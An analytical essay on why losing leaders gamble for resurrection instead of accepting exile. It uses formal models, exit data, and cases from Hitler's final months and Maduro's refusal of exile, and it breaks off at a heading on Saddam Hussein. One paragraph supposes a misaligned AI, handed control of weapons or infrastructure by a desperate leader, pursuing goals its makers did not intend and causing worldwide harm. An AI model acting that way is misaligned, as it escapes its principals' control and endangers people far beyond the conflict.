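# Desperation that no personal safe exit can relieve

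## What does a safe exit change for a leader who is losing?

Gambling for resurrection means taking a risky course with poor average results because only an unlikely success would save the person who chooses it. Political scientists use the term mostly for a president or dictator who is losing a war and keeps fighting, or widens the war, although the country would do better to settle. The term also covers a ruler who starts a war abroad to survive trouble at home. One proposed remedy is a safe exit (or exit guarantee), a promise that a leader who gives up power will keep life, liberty and usually some wealth, through exile or immunity.

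Rulers have often taken such exits. The political scientist Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, recalls that Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. He calls such exile a "golden parachute". It offends justice because the ruler's victims see no trial, but its defenders reply that it can end a dictatorship or a war sooner. They assume that the leader believes the promise and wants what it offers.

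### Why a losing leader fights on

The best-known formal treatment of gambling for resurrection is Downs and Rocke (1994), *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. In their model, a head of state knows far more about a foreign conflict than the citizens do. The citizens cannot tell whether a war was a sensible risk when it began, so they keep or dismiss the leader according to how it turns out. This rule restrains adventurous leaders, though it sometimes removes one who made the best possible decision in a hard case. It also gives a leader who is losing a reason to fight on, because stopping means losing office, while continuing might still bring victory and keep the leader in power. The leader therefore continues a war that fully informed citizens would end.

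This argument applies even to a clear-headed leader who fears nothing worse than dismissal. It does assume that the leader's personal losses are limited. If dismissal is the worst that can happen to the leader, and the leader already expects it, a bigger defeat leaves the leader no worse off, though it does more harm to the country.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, reached a similar result without assuming that the leader hides anything. In their model, a leader needs a majority of the selectorate, the group whose backing keeps a leader in power. The better the conflict turns out, the more likely each member is to support the leader. Because a majority decides, a slightly better outcome greatly raises the leader's chance of staying in power when support is near half, but barely raises it when support is far below half.

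The effect can be strong. Suppose a selectorate has 200 members, the outcome is measured from 0 (total loss) to 1 (total victory), and each member's chance of supporting the leader equals the outcome. By Goemans and Fey's formula, a certain outcome of 0.4 gives the leader about an 8% chance of staying in office. If the leader instead chooses a military plan with even odds of 0.2 or 0.6, the country's average outcome is still 0.4, but the leader's chance of staying in office rises to about 46%. For a leader in a comfortable position, the same kind of gamble would lower that chance, so the leader would avoid it.

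Goemans and Fey use Germany in the winter of 1916–17 as their historical case. They argue that its political leaders were by then so desperate for an adequate peace that they launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain understood the submarine danger but still would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary.

### What leaders lose along with office

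Many rulers risk worse than dismissal when they lose power. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) tracks what happened to 2,130 leaders from 164 countries, who held power between 1919 and 2003, in the year after they left. Regular exits follow a country's rules and conventions (elections, term limits, voluntary retirement), while irregular exits break them and usually involve force (coups, revolts, assassinations, foreign invasion). About 8% of the leaders who left in a regular manner suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly.

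However, Goemans counts exile as a punishment, even though most exit guarantees offer exile. Of the 473 leaders in his table who lost office irregularly, 192 went into exile, 105 went to jail or house arrest and 83 died violently, so exile makes up half of the 80%. Jail and death alone are a better measure of what a guarantee could save a leader from. They come to about 40% after an irregular exit and 2.5% after a regular one, which is still a ratio of about sixteen to one.

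The pattern does not depend on the period. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a larger data set covering 1875 to 2004. Among leaders whose domestic opponents forced them out irregularly, 19% escaped punishment, 43% went into exile, 18% went to prison and 20% died. This data set also stops tracking leaders a year after they leave office, so it misses later punishments. For example, it lists Augusto Pinochet of Chile as unpunished after the transition of 1989, though he was under arrest in Britain nine years later.

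Goemans and colleagues point out that most European and North American leaders can expect a comfortable retirement after a foreign policy failure, while many autocrats cannot. Escalating may make sense to a leader who expects prison, even if it looks mad to an observer who thinks only the leader's job is at stake. Goemans similarly argues that German and Russian leaders in the First World War kept fighting a war they knew they were losing because of what they expected to happen to them after leaving office.

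Goemans also found that losing a war makes a large difference to a leader's fate. If punishment could get no worse past some point, as the theory assumes, defeat would make little difference. By his estimates, a leader at peace who came to power irregularly in a mixed regime, between democracy and autocracy, has a 15% risk of irregular removal within a year. After starting and losing a war, the risk is 37%. Over five years the risks are 33% and 62%. Goemans concludes that these findings refute Downs and Rocke's premise that even defeat leaves a leader no worse off.

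The objection is strongest against the idea that insecure leaders *start* wars as gambles. It is weaker when a war is already going badly, because the leader can no longer have peace on the old terms and must choose between a humiliating settlement and probable defeat. Goemans's estimates do not compare those two options. He also allows that gambling may be worthwhile for leaders who already fear a coup, since losing the war would add little to the punishment they expect. Leaders gamble when settling looks nearly as bad as losing, and a safe exit is meant to make settling look better.

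### A simple model of the choice

A short inequality makes the argument exact. Let p be the chance that the gamble succeeds. Let W, L and S be the values that the leader places on winning, losing and settling, and let g be what the guarantee adds to settling. The leader gambles when

pW + (1 − p)L > S + g.

The left side is the average value of the gamble. On the right is the value of giving up, with the guarantee included. The term g has three parts:

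g = q × w × D.

Here D is the gain in safety, the difference between the fate the guarantee promises and the fate the leader would otherwise expect after settling. The leader's belief that the promise will hold is q, which runs from 0 (the leader thinks it is a trap) to 1 (the leader trusts it completely). The weight the leader puts on personal fate is w, also from 0 to 1.

Suppose the gamble has a one in five chance of success (p = 0.2), with W = 100 and L = 0, so it is worth 20 on average. Settling without a guarantee is worth only S = 5, so the leader gambles. If the leader fully trusts a guarantee with D = 35 and cares fully about personal safety, the value of settling rises to 40, twice that of the gamble.

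The same offer fails with a leader who fully trusts the guarantee but cares little about their own survival. At w = 0.05, the guarantee adds only 1.75, which brings the value of settling to 6.75, so the leader keeps fighting. The offer also fails with a leader who badly wants to live but doubts the guarantee will be honored. At q = 0.3 and w = 1, settling is worth 15.5, still short of 20.

| Leader | q | w | Value of the guarantee | Value of settling | Leader gambles if the chance of success is above |
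|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no guarantee | – | – | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Trusts the promise and values safety | 1 | 1 | 35 | 40 | 40% |
| Trusts the promise, barely values safety | 1 | 0.05 | 1.75 | 6.75 | about 7% |
| Values safety, doubts the promise | 0.3 | 1 | 10.5 | 15.5 | about 16% |

The last column is the most useful, since nobody knows p exactly. A guarantee that works in full keeps the leader from gambling when the chance of success is anywhere between 5% and 40%. For the leader who barely values safety, it prevents the gamble only between 5% and 7%.

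The two failures call for different remedies, though they can look identical in a single negotiation because the leader refuses in both cases. With D at 35, q × w must exceed about 0.43 for the guarantee to beat a gamble worth 20. For the doubter, a more reliable host country or money paid in advance might raise q from 0.3 to 0.45, which would change the decision. A richer offer could also change it by raising D to a little over 50. For the leader whose w is 0.05, q is already at its maximum, so better guarantors would add nothing. D would have to exceed 300, which is three times what the leader expects to get from outright victory and more than any exit offer could be worth.

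The inequality also assumes that only a leader who settles gets the guarantee. If a leader can gamble, fail and still collect it, losing is worth 35 instead of 0 and the gamble is worth 48. Settling at 40 is then worse than gambling, even for a leader with q and w both at 1. An exit that stays open whatever happens insures the leader against losing, so to change the decision, the offer has to lapse once the leader gambles.

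Idi Amin's career fits this well. In 1978 he faced a collapsing economy and a mutiny, and sent troops into Tanzania after the rebels. Goemans cites contemporaries who agreed that the invasion was mainly meant to deal with the threat from Amin's own army. Amin lost the presidency because of the war but still ended up in the Saudi villa. It is hard to know whether he counted on a refuge when he ordered the invasion.

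The numbers are illustrative. Real leaders do not make such explicit calculations, and they misjudge their chances. Love of power is part of W in the model, because exile cannot restore the office. If W is 250, the gamble is worth 50, which is more than the full guarantee. Exit offers can therefore fail even with a leader who is not indifferent to death.

The limited evidence on distrust suggests that q has fallen for leaders who presided over atrocities. International courts have pursued more former leaders since the 1990s. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compares leaders who presided over atrocities with other leaders. The two groups used to go into exile at virtually the same rate, but more recently the culpable leaders have been about six times less likely to flee abroad. An earlier paper by Krcmaric, *The Price of Justice*, treats Pinochet's arrest in Britain in 1998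 as the shock that changed expectations, because no foreign state had previously arrested a leader for international crimes. Krcmaric argues that without the prospect of a safe exile, culpable leaders cling to power and gamble for resurrection when they would otherwise have fled.

That finding is also evidence about w. If brutal rulers had mostly been indifferent to their own survival, they would not have left at the same rate as everyone else while exile was safe, and a change in its safety would hardly have affected their decisions. Many of them evidently do want to live out their days in comfort. For them the problem is whether the promise of safety is credible, which can in principle improve. Low w is the harder problem because it remains even when a leader fully believes the promise, and so it limits what exit guarantees can do.

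### Three kinds of desperation

Low w can come from valuing a cause, or honour as the cause defines it, above personal survival. Hitler is the obvious candidate for a leader of this kind. Even if such a leader faces certain death after defeat, which makes D as large as it could be, the offer of a safe exit carries almost no weight. The leader may even take it as an insult, since accepting it would betray the cause.

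A safe exit can also fail because of the ruling group, even when the leader mainly wants to save himself. In a shared-fate regime, the members expect to lose safety, status or property together if it falls, whatever happens to the leader. His exile does not protect the colonels, ministers and police chiefs who stay behind. Goemans mentions that after Greece's disastrous war with Turkey, many of King Constantine I's ministers were punished as well as the king. He also notes that defeat often brings a reorganisation of the army that ends officers' careers, and that a coup may be the officers' own gamble for resurrection. A leader who accepts exile may therefore only make way for a successor who fights on. In such a regime, w has to stand for the weight that the people who decide put on the leader's fate, which may be close to zero. They might respond to a group guarantee, a promise that protects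 a community, institution or class of officials.

Fear for the country is a different case, because the leader may be in no personal danger at all. A government that expects a rival to overtake it may prefer a war now to a weaker position later. This is the logic of preventive war, and it rests on a commitment problem in which a deal would suit both sides today, but one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. A pension for the head of state does not change the rival's growth. D and w are both small here, so an exit guarantee can have very little effect.

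Artificial intelligence raises the stakes of all three. Goemans and Fey list a new weapon or strategy among the ways a leader can deliberately add risk to a bad position, and a powerful AI system could be that weapon, whether the losing side builds it, steals it or accepts its offer of help. The danger is reckless AI empowerment, which means giving an AI system control over weapons, infrastructure or major decisions without adequate grounds to trust it. If nobody can vouch for the system, the leader has to guess p, and desperate people tend to guess high. On the numbers above, a leader who puts the chance of success at 45% will turn down even a guarantee that he trusts and wants. L includes only the leader's own losses from failure, so a ruler who expects to die anyway can set it at zero whether the failure destroys one army or spreads across the world. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals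 its makers or users did not intend, could cause a worldwide failure, which would also harm neutral countries and the governments that had offered the exit.

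## Would any offer have moved Hitler?

As far as the record shows, no Allied government ever offered Hitler exile. The belief that he would have refused it is an inference from what he said and the choices he did have, such as the chance to leave Berlin in April 1945. This inference is harder than it looks, because a leader who expects execution has much the same reason to fight on as one who does not care whether he lives.

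### What the Allies planned for him

In *Enter Dahlerus*, Watt (1970) found in the cabinet papers for 1939 that, within weeks of the outbreak of war, British ministers would not consider peace with any German government that contained Nazi leaders. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, was then sending peace feelers to London through a Swedish intermediary, Birger Dahlerus. In December 1939 the senior official at the Foreign Office told Dahlerus that Germany would have to change its regime.

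By 1942 British ministers were discussing punishment. In *Treatment of War Criminals* (1942), a secret War Cabinet paper, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden proposed that the Allies decide Hitler's fate without a trial, as they had decided Napoleon's. Napoleon died a prisoner on St Helena, so the precedent did not require an execution, but it was far from a safe exit. Eden also wanted to stop war criminals from finding asylum in neutral countries. Two weeks later Winston Churchill, the prime minister, told his cabinet that if Hitler fell into British hands "we shall certainly put him to death". Opinio Juris' *Churchill on War Crimes Trials* (2006) quotes the minutes, in which Churchill suggests the electric chair.

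The Allies made part of this policy public. Roosevelt (1943), in *Statement Warning Neutral Nations Against Asylum for War Criminals*, predicted that Hitler would one day try to escape from Germany, and told neutral governments not to shelter him or other Axis leaders. The United States then asked neutral governments individually for assurances. In the US State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Ireland (Gray)* (1944), Secretary of State Cordell Hull reported favourable replies from Sweden, Spain and Switzerland and asked for the same assurance from Ireland. Tittmann (1943), an American diplomat at the Vatican, forwarded a less definite reply, which said only that the Holy See would follow natural and international law and Christian charity.

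Hitler could not be certain that the Allies would execute him. *HITLER'S FATE* (Grey River Argus, September 1944), a New Zealand newspaper report based on the London press, said the Allies were still choosing between banishment and a military court. But nobody promised him his life, and a promise from one ally would not have bound the others. The Czechoslovak government in exile had already resolved to put on trial and execute those responsible for atrocities in its country, with Hitler at the head of the list. In the model above, a guarantee that nobody has offered adds nothing to the value of settling, however large w (the weight a leader puts on his own fate) is. His decision to fight on is therefore not enough to show how much he valued his life.

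### Unconditional surrender and the length of the war

At the Casablanca conference with Churchill in January 1943, Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only the unconditional surrender of Germany, Italy and Japan, with no terms promised in advance. According to a HistoryNet account that is very critical of the policy, Roosevelt wanted to reassure Stalin that the western Allies would not make a separate peace, and to calm anger at home over a recent deal with Admiral Darlan, a French collaborator. His conviction that the Allies had ended the First World War too softly was behind both aims.

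Dwight Eisenhower, the American general, thought the demand for unconditional surrender could only cause more deaths. He later described the logic of gambling for resurrection when he remarked that a man who must choose between mounting a scaffold and charging twenty bayonets might as well charge. HistoryNet also cites German officers who might have overthrown Hitler. Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence and a secret opponent of the regime, believed the announcement had removed the last means of ending the war early. Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben had been ready to act against Hitler, but said after Casablanca that no honourable man could now lead Germany into such a situation. General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief of operations, told the court at Nuremberg that the demand had been crucial to his refusal to join the conspiracy.

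The opposing case is that the conspirators acted anyway. Hatton, in *The western allies, the German opposition, and the search for peace, 1939-1944*, notes that they tried to kill Hitler with a bomb in March 1943, two months after Casablanca. By the attempt of 20 July 1944, their leaders had accepted that Germany would have to surrender unconditionally. Hatton argues that no Allied assurance would have made the July bomb kill Hitler or prevented the bungling in Berlin afterwards.

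Despite what he said after Casablanca, Witzleben joined the July plot, and the regime hanged him for it. Jodl was on trial for his life when he blamed the Allies, so he had a motive to shift blame. Still, we cannot tell from the men who acted without assurances how many others stayed away for lack of them. The demand for unconditional surrender probably reduced support for the conspiracy, though nobody can say whether by enough to matter.

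Italy is a better example for the critics. After the king dismissed Mussolini in July 1943, the new government already wanted to leave the war and opened secret talks, but Roosevelt's initial demand that the king and his new premier be removed delayed them. According to HistoryNet, the talks stalled for more than six weeks, during which Germany moved 24 divisions into Italy.

Most of this argument concerns people who might have removed or replaced a dictator. It contains no evidence that softer terms would have changed Hitler's own mind. In an interview about why Germany held out, the documentary maker Laurence Rees and the historian Ian Kershaw discuss how Göring, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels and the SS chief Heinrich Himmler talked of a negotiated peace. Kershaw says Hitler repeatedly ruled it out.

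### From November 1918 to the bunker

Hitler's refusal began with how the previous war ended. In November 1918 a revolution broke out in Germany, Kaiser Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands, and a new civilian government signed an armistice. The Nazis taught that politicians and Jews had stabbed an undefeated army in the back. Ewald Reynitz, one of the stenographers at Hitler's military conferences, recalls in *Witness to Barbarism* that Hitler and his circle constantly repeated this story of the "November Criminals". Reynitz thought Hitler saw his own campaigns as a continuation of the First World War. A 1945 Nazi text in Calvin University's collection similarly describes the fighting as the last act of a drama that Germans had abandoned just before the end in 1918.

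Long before anyone threatened to execute him, Hitler vowed repeatedly that there would never be another November 1918. He said so to the Reichstag on 1 September 1939, the day he invaded Poland, and added that he would either win or not live to see the end. Kershaw regards the memory of 1918 as central to Hitler's thinking, and says that Hitler considered a fight to the last bullet far preferable to capitulation. Yet the ending Hitler despised had included a safe exit for the ruler. The Dutch refused to hand Kaiser Wilhelm over, and he lived in the Netherlands until he died in 1941.

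Kershaw says that in December 1944 Hitler told his Luftwaffe adjutant, Nicolaus von Below, "we can go down but we'll take a world with us". This famous remark is better evidence of how Hitler felt about capitulation than of any plan, since only one listener reported it and Hitler never ordered the use of Germany's nerve agents.

Hitler may also have thought that he could still win. In *At Hitler's Side*, von Below describes Hitler's hopes for new jet fighters and for a split between the Soviet Union and the western powers. In mid-April 1945 Hitler told his troops that Roosevelt's death would bring a decisive change in the war, though von Below could not tell how much of this Hitler believed. According to Rees and Kershaw in *Hitler in April 1945*, his immediate entourage did not hear him admit defeat until 22 April. Some of his obstinacy may therefore have come from false hope rather than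 ideology or fear.

The destruction order of 19 March 1945 is harder to explain by hope. The day before, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, had given Hitler a memorandum predicting that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks. Speer asked him to preserve what the population would need to survive. Hitler responded by ordering the demolition of transport, communications, industry and supplies throughout the Reich. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* quotes the official justification, which was to do lasting damage to the enemy's striking power.

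Speer recorded a different justification. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946) includes the letter he wrote to Hitler on 29 March, repeating what Hitler had told him on the evening of the memorandum. Hitler had said that if the war was lost, the German nation would perish too. He saw no need to keep even the basis for a primitive existence, because the nation had proved the weaker one and the good men had already fallen.

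Speer was a defendant when he read this letter aloud, and he had an obvious interest in appearing as the man who saved German industry. The letter is still better evidence than ordinary testimony, because he had written it to Hitler, who knew exactly what they had said to each other. Its weight is limited, though, because Speer himself added "unless I misunderstood you", and because von Below thought the order was largely impossible to carry out with so much already in ruins. Speer obstructed the order with the help of officials and local commanders, and by the end of March he had persuaded Hitler to let him control how it was carried out.

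On 22 April Hitler had to decide whether to leave Berlin. TIME's *GERMANY*, published shortly after the war, includes the stenographer Gerhard Herrgesell's account of that afternoon's conference. Hitler said ten or twenty times, in different words, that he would die in the city, and he called this the greatest service he could do for the nation's honour. His senior commander, Wilhelm Keitel, and his secretary, Martin Bormann, argued hard against his staying. According to Papers Past's *HITLER ADAMANT*, another press report of the time, they urged him to go to southern Germany or Norway.

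By 29 April, Soviet troops were within a few hundred feet of Hitler's headquarters. *Hunting Hitler Part II* (Bradsher) reconstructs that day from interrogations and memoirs. Helmuth Weidling, the commandant of Berlin, suggested that Hitler break out with the surviving garrison, but Hitler refused outright. Couriers had already left with copies of his political testament. *The Allied Decision to Arrest the Donitz Government* (Steinert, 1988) explains that the testament made Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz president and supreme commander. In it, Hitler also expelled Göring and Himmler from the party as traitors because they had tried to negotiate with the western Allies. He killed himself on 30 April.

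### Ideology or fear of punishment?

One explanation is that ideology had made Hitler's survival nearly worthless to him, so w was close to zero. The rival explanation is that he wanted to live but knew the Allies would kill him. Both predict that he would fight to the end, and are consistent with his suicide once Soviet soldiers were a few streets away.

Hitler's last conversations offer some evidence that he feared punishment. He told his secretaries that he never wanted to fall into enemy hands, alive or dead, and that Mussolini's fate showed how the enemy would treat him. Italian partisans had just shot Mussolini, and a crowd had abused his body in Milan. When Johann Rattenhuber, the head of Hitler's bodyguard, said that escape was still possible, Hitler answered that fleeing would mean capture by the Russians. He then spoke of a mission from heaven, and Rattenhuber concluded that fear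 had left him unable to think clearly. Erich Kempka, Hitler's driver, reported an order to burn Hitler's body so that the Russians could not display it.

In these conversations Hitler dreaded humiliation, and he chose death to avoid it. A promise of a comfortable old age abroad would have spared him a cage in Moscow, but he would have had to accept it from his enemies after a surrender, which he also considered humiliating.

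The strongest evidence that Hitler acted from ideology is what he tried to arrange for after his death. A man who feared only for his own life would not have cared whether Germany negotiated after he died, and might have hoped that it would. Hitler used his testament to disown the two most prominent men who had tried to negotiate. He also sent Keitel a message that he would kill himself rather than surrender, and on his last evening he still refused to let the Berlin garrison capitulate. Eva Braun, whom he had just married, said he would wait to die until he knew the couriers had delivered his papers.

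Hitler's refusal to fly south on 22 April is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Southern Germany offered him more days of life and some chance of hiding, though no lasting safety. A man who wanted above all to stay alive would probably have gone. But Kershaw describes Hitler by then as a mental and physical wreck, so we may learn little from this choice about what he would have done in 1943.

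The destruction order is weaker evidence than its notoriety suggests. It shows how little Hitler valued the lives of ordinary Germans after a defeat, not how much he valued his own. A selfish tyrant who expected to die could have given the same order, since other people would suffer the consequences. The order's only link to ideology is the reason Speer recorded, that a defeated nation deserved to perish.

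Hitler was also inconsistent about the future. At the conference on 22 April he said Göring would negotiate after Hitler's death, and Herrgesell could not tell whether this was an order or a prediction. When Jodl spoke of armies that might still save Berlin, Hitler shrugged and told him to do whatever he wanted. A week later Hitler released his staff from their oath and hoped they would reach the Americans or the British.

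Ideology seems to explain why Hitler would not surrender, while fear of capture explains much of how and when he died. The early date of his vow is strong evidence for the role of ideology, because in 1939 he was not yet facing execution. An offer made between 1943 and 1945 would almost certainly have failed. If w was as low as the testament suggests, even a perfect guarantee of safety would have mattered little to him. If w was high, he would still have had to believe that Stalin, the Czechoslovaks and the Poles would all leave him in peace. Because distrust alone would have been enough to make him refuse, he is a poorer test of the cause-driven leader than his reputation implies, and leaders who turned down real offers are a better one.

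### The subordinates who wanted to live

Several of the men around Hitler behaved quite differently. As early as 1939, Göring's emissaries had told British intelligence that he was prepared to act against Hitler if he could get acceptable peace terms, though the Foreign Office greatly doubted this. On 23 April 1945, from southern Germany, Göring offered to take over the leadership. *Telegram from Göring to Hitler* (1945) said that he would treat the conditions of Hitler's succession decree as fulfilled and act for the good of the nation. Bormann used the telegram to finish turning Hitler against Göring.

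Himmler began seeking a deal before the Allies landed in France. Waller, in *Himmler Pitches Washington*, a historical article published by the CIA, describes a secret proposal that reached Roosevelt in March 1944. Himmler's emissaries had suggested to an American intelligence officer in Stockholm that Himmler would oust Hitler and make peace with the West. Himmler tried again in April 1945, and Hitler stripped him of all his offices. Steinert notes that President Harry Truman seemed interested in these later approaches at first, but a senator's public refusal to negotiate with members of Hitler's government ended the matter. Göring and Himmler both hoped to keep power under a new arrangement rather than simply retire, which gave the Allies another reason to refuse them.

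Karl Wolff, the senior SS general in Italy, had more to offer the Allies. In March 1945 he began secret talks in Switzerland with Allen Dulles, the American intelligence chief there. Representatives of the German forces in Italy signed a surrender on 29 April, the day before Hitler's death, and Dönitz had to accept it when he took office. Wolff was not among the defendants at the main Nuremberg trial. Historians disagree about whether Dulles had promised him protection.

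Dönitz began trying to end the war almost at once. He wanted a series of partial surrenders, so that as many soldiers and civilians as possible could reach the western zones of occupation. One in north-western Germany took effect on 5 May. Eisenhower then refused anything short of a general surrender and allowed only a 48-hour delay. Jodl signed on 7 May, a week after Hitler's suicide. Kershaw observes that most of the surviving leaders now tried to save themselves. Goebbels, who killed himself, was one of the few exceptions.

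This sequence suggests that Hitler personally had prolonged the war, although some of the fighting would have stopped in early May even if he had lived. Berlin fell two days after he died, American and Soviet troops had already cut Germany in half, and the surrender in Italy had come without his consent. His death still mattered because, while he lived, only he could authorise a general surrender, and he would not do it.

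### How one man could hold them

Terror was one reason the others could not act sooner. After the July plot the regime killed suspected opponents and shot soldiers and civilians for defeatism. On 18 March 1945 Hitler had eight officers shot over a failure to destroy a bridge, and he announced it in the armed forces bulletin as a warning. Even his closest associates had to let SS guards search their briefcases for explosives before they entered his shelter. Speer testified that in February he planned to kill Hitler, Goebbels and Bormann by putting poison gas into the shelter's air intake, but found that Hitler had ordered a four-metre chimney built around it. His testimony was the court's only evidence of his intentions.

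Kershaw gives equal weight to the lack of any body that could depose Hitler. Italy had a king, who gave people someone other than Mussolini to be loyal to, and a Fascist Grand Council, which met and turned against Mussolini. Hitler had refused to create a senate of the Nazi party, and years of personal rule had split the German government into rival parts. Göring, Goebbels, Bormann and Speer never came together as a group. According to Speer, no one even organised a joint approach to Hitler about ending the war. Some of the men around Hitler thought their role was to take orders and others saw themselves as experts, while Goebbels, Bormann and a few more pressed him to fight harder.

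Kershaw's remaining explanation is complicity. The Nazi leaders knew what they had done in the East and saw no future for themselves once the regime fell, so they acted as if they had no way back. The events of May 1945 suggest that complicity influenced them less than terror did. Hitler's death on 30 April made them no less guilty and no safer from the Allies, yet most of them chose surrender as soon as they were free to. Complicity may have mainly kept them loyal while Hitler lived, since none of them could expect the Allies to reward them for betraying him.

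An offer to such people has to overcome a danger that the other side does not control. Let s be the chance that a subordinate's attempt to end the war succeeds, V the value to him of the life the enemy promises, and B the value of waiting for defeat and hoping to survive it. If failure means death, worth zero, he acts when

sV > B.

Suppose a minister values waiting at 10 and the promised life at 40. He then needs a better than one in four chance of success to act. If terror cuts that chance to one in ten, the promised life would have to be worth more than 100, which is what outright victory was worth to the leader in the earlier example. Even a promise the minister trusts therefore cannot do much if he expects the SS to shoot him first.

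The inequality also helps to explain why so few people acted near the end. Kershaw describes the common calculation in 1945 that the war was lost anyway, so it made no sense to risk one's life when the Americans or British might soon arrive. Waiting became more attractive as defeat became certain, so an offer to men with nothing but their offices would have done more good in 1943 than in April 1945. Wolff had a much better chance of success than any minister in Berlin because he was far from the capital, among commanders who could stop a whole front from fighting. He could also end the fighting there without removing Hitler.

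Allied policy made little use of such differences. Roosevelt's warning to neutral countries covered Axis leaders and "their tools" alike. Eden's 1942 paper separated a small group of leaders from everyone else and promised the rest a legal trial, but offered no credit to those who helped to end the war. Churchill came closest to that idea after the surrender. In a note of 14 May 1945, quoted by Steinert, he wrote that if Dönitz proved a useful tool, the Allies would have to set this against his war crimes. The Allies arrested Dönitz nine days later, and the court at Nuremberg sentenced him to ten years.

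## Do leaders who refuse exile distrust the offer or not want it?

Leaders who turn down exile rarely give reliable reasons. A leader may doubt the promise (low q) or put little weight on his own safety (low w). He may also trust the promise and want to live, but refuse because he is overconfident and expects to keep both his life and his office by staying. A convincing threat might change an overconfident leader's mind, but better guarantors would not.

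### How to read a refusal

| Evidence | Leader distrusts the promise | Leader puts a cause above his life | Leader expects to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparations for flight | Secret ones, to a place he trusts | None for himself | Few, or very late |
| Family and money | Abroad or ready to move | No attempt to secure his own comfort | Still at home, since he sees no hurry |
| Private statements | Worries about who will protect him | The same talk of duty as in public | Talk of bluffs, rescue and time in hand |
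| Response to better terms | Bargains over guarantees and may accept | Refuses whatever the terms | Bargains for time or a share of power |
| Conduct once defeat is plain | Flees if he can | Stays | Looks for a way out, perhaps too late |

Public speeches are the least useful evidence. A ruler who wants his soldiers to keep fighting has to tell them that he will never leave, whatever he is planning. He also has to hide any preparations, because his supporters could rush to desert him if they saw his family boarding a plane. A lack of visible preparations is therefore weak evidence that he wants to stay. Finding preparations is better evidence that he is willing to leave, though bodyguards also plan escape routes for rulers who never intend to use them.

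A leader's response to better terms is usually the best evidence of why he refused exile. If he cares nothing for his own safety, he has little reason to bargain over immunity or bank accounts, unless he wants them for his family and followers or is playing for time. But governments that improve an offer tend to raise the threat as well, so a leader who finally accepts may have changed his mind about the promise or about his chances if he stays.

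### Maduro bargained, then waited

US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in Caracas on 3 January 2026, after he had refused exile for months. Most of what newspapers have reported about the offers comes from anonymous officials and associates, but a few points are on the record. According to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026), Trump said he told Maduro to surrender when they spoke about a week before the raid. The National Catholic Register's *Vatican Confirms It Tried to Mediate With Maduro to Avoid Military Intervention* reported the Vatican's acknowledgment that it had tried to mediate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio publicly called the American offers very generous, though he was defending the raid at the time.

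The earliest reported offer to Maduro dates from May 2025. Israel Hayom's *How oil lobbyists, hawks fought over Venezuela policy* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting based on unnamed sources, describes exile with an amnesty from US drug charges and an end to sanctions on Maduro and some of his officials. He rejected this and several similar offers. In August the United States doubled its reward for his arrest to $50 million, which is unlikely to have made him trust its promises more.

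On 21 November Maduro and Trump spoke by phone for less than fifteen minutes. *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call, options narrow for Venezuela leader*, a Reuters report by Parraga, Spetalnick and Kinosian (2025), relied on four unnamed people briefed on the call. Three of them said Maduro was willing to leave if he and his family received a full legal amnesty. He wanted an end to all US sanctions and to his case before the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for atrocities, and he asked for sanctions relief for more than 100 officials. Trump refused most of this and gave him a week to leave for a country of his choice.

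Two more offers reportedly came in late December, one of exile in Turkey and one of asylum in Russia. TheWrap's *Maduro's 'Regular Public Dancing' Was a Factor in Trump's Decision*, relaying the New York Times, cites American and Venezuelan officials who took part in back-channel talks and said Maduro turned down Turkey. An unnamed source told the Washington Post, as summarised in NDTV's *Nicolas Maduro Rejected Asylum Offers While US Planned His Capture*, that in Russia he could have kept his money and Vladimir Putin would have guaranteed his security. IntelliNews' *Russia offered Maduro asylum via Vatican before US capture, sources say* (2026) relays a different account from the Spanish newspaper ABC, also from anonymous sources, in which Maduro demanded complete immunity, financial assurances and a comfortable standard of living, and feared losing control of his assets abroad. The same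 account says that Syria's former president, Bashar al-Assad, whom Russia was already sheltering, lives there in isolation.

If these reports are even roughly right, Maduro was not a cause-driven leader, because a man indifferent to his own fate would not hold out for a better life in Moscow. Some of his demands also look like reasonable distrust. Trump had no power to close an ICC case, and an amnesty limited to drug charges would have left Maduro open to others. American prosecutors added one such charge, for torture, nine months after his capture (PBS News, *New U.S. indictment charges former Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro with torture*, 2026). He is due to stand trial in June 2027 (Deese, *Ex-Venezuelan dictator Nicolas Maduro and wife scheduled for June 2027 trial*, 2026).

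Overconfidence explains the timing better than distrust does. In The New York Times' *The Fall of a Strongman*, people close to Maduro said he repeatedly insisted that the Americans would not dare to attack Caracas. In late December he told friends he still had time to negotiate a deal to stay, or to leave when he chose. When the explosions began, some of his circle thought they were hearing a coup. The Washington Post's sources said he thought the November call had gone well and that he could survive until the next elections. He had also asked for two or three years to hand over power, according to press reports collected in Harici's *Washington Post reveals Vatican's secret talks with US to secure Russian asylum*.

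Maduro's behaviour fits his former associates' story, though they have a motive to blame a fallen ruler's vanity. *The mistake that cost Maduro everything* (The Star, 2026) recounts that he spent New Year's Eve at home in Caracas with an American fleet offshore. If p in the earlier model is the chance that the threat is a bluff, Maduro seems to have put it well above the 40% at which even a fully trusted guarantee fails. He had already survived years of sanctions, protests and plots.

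### Saddam Hussein was offered no guarantee

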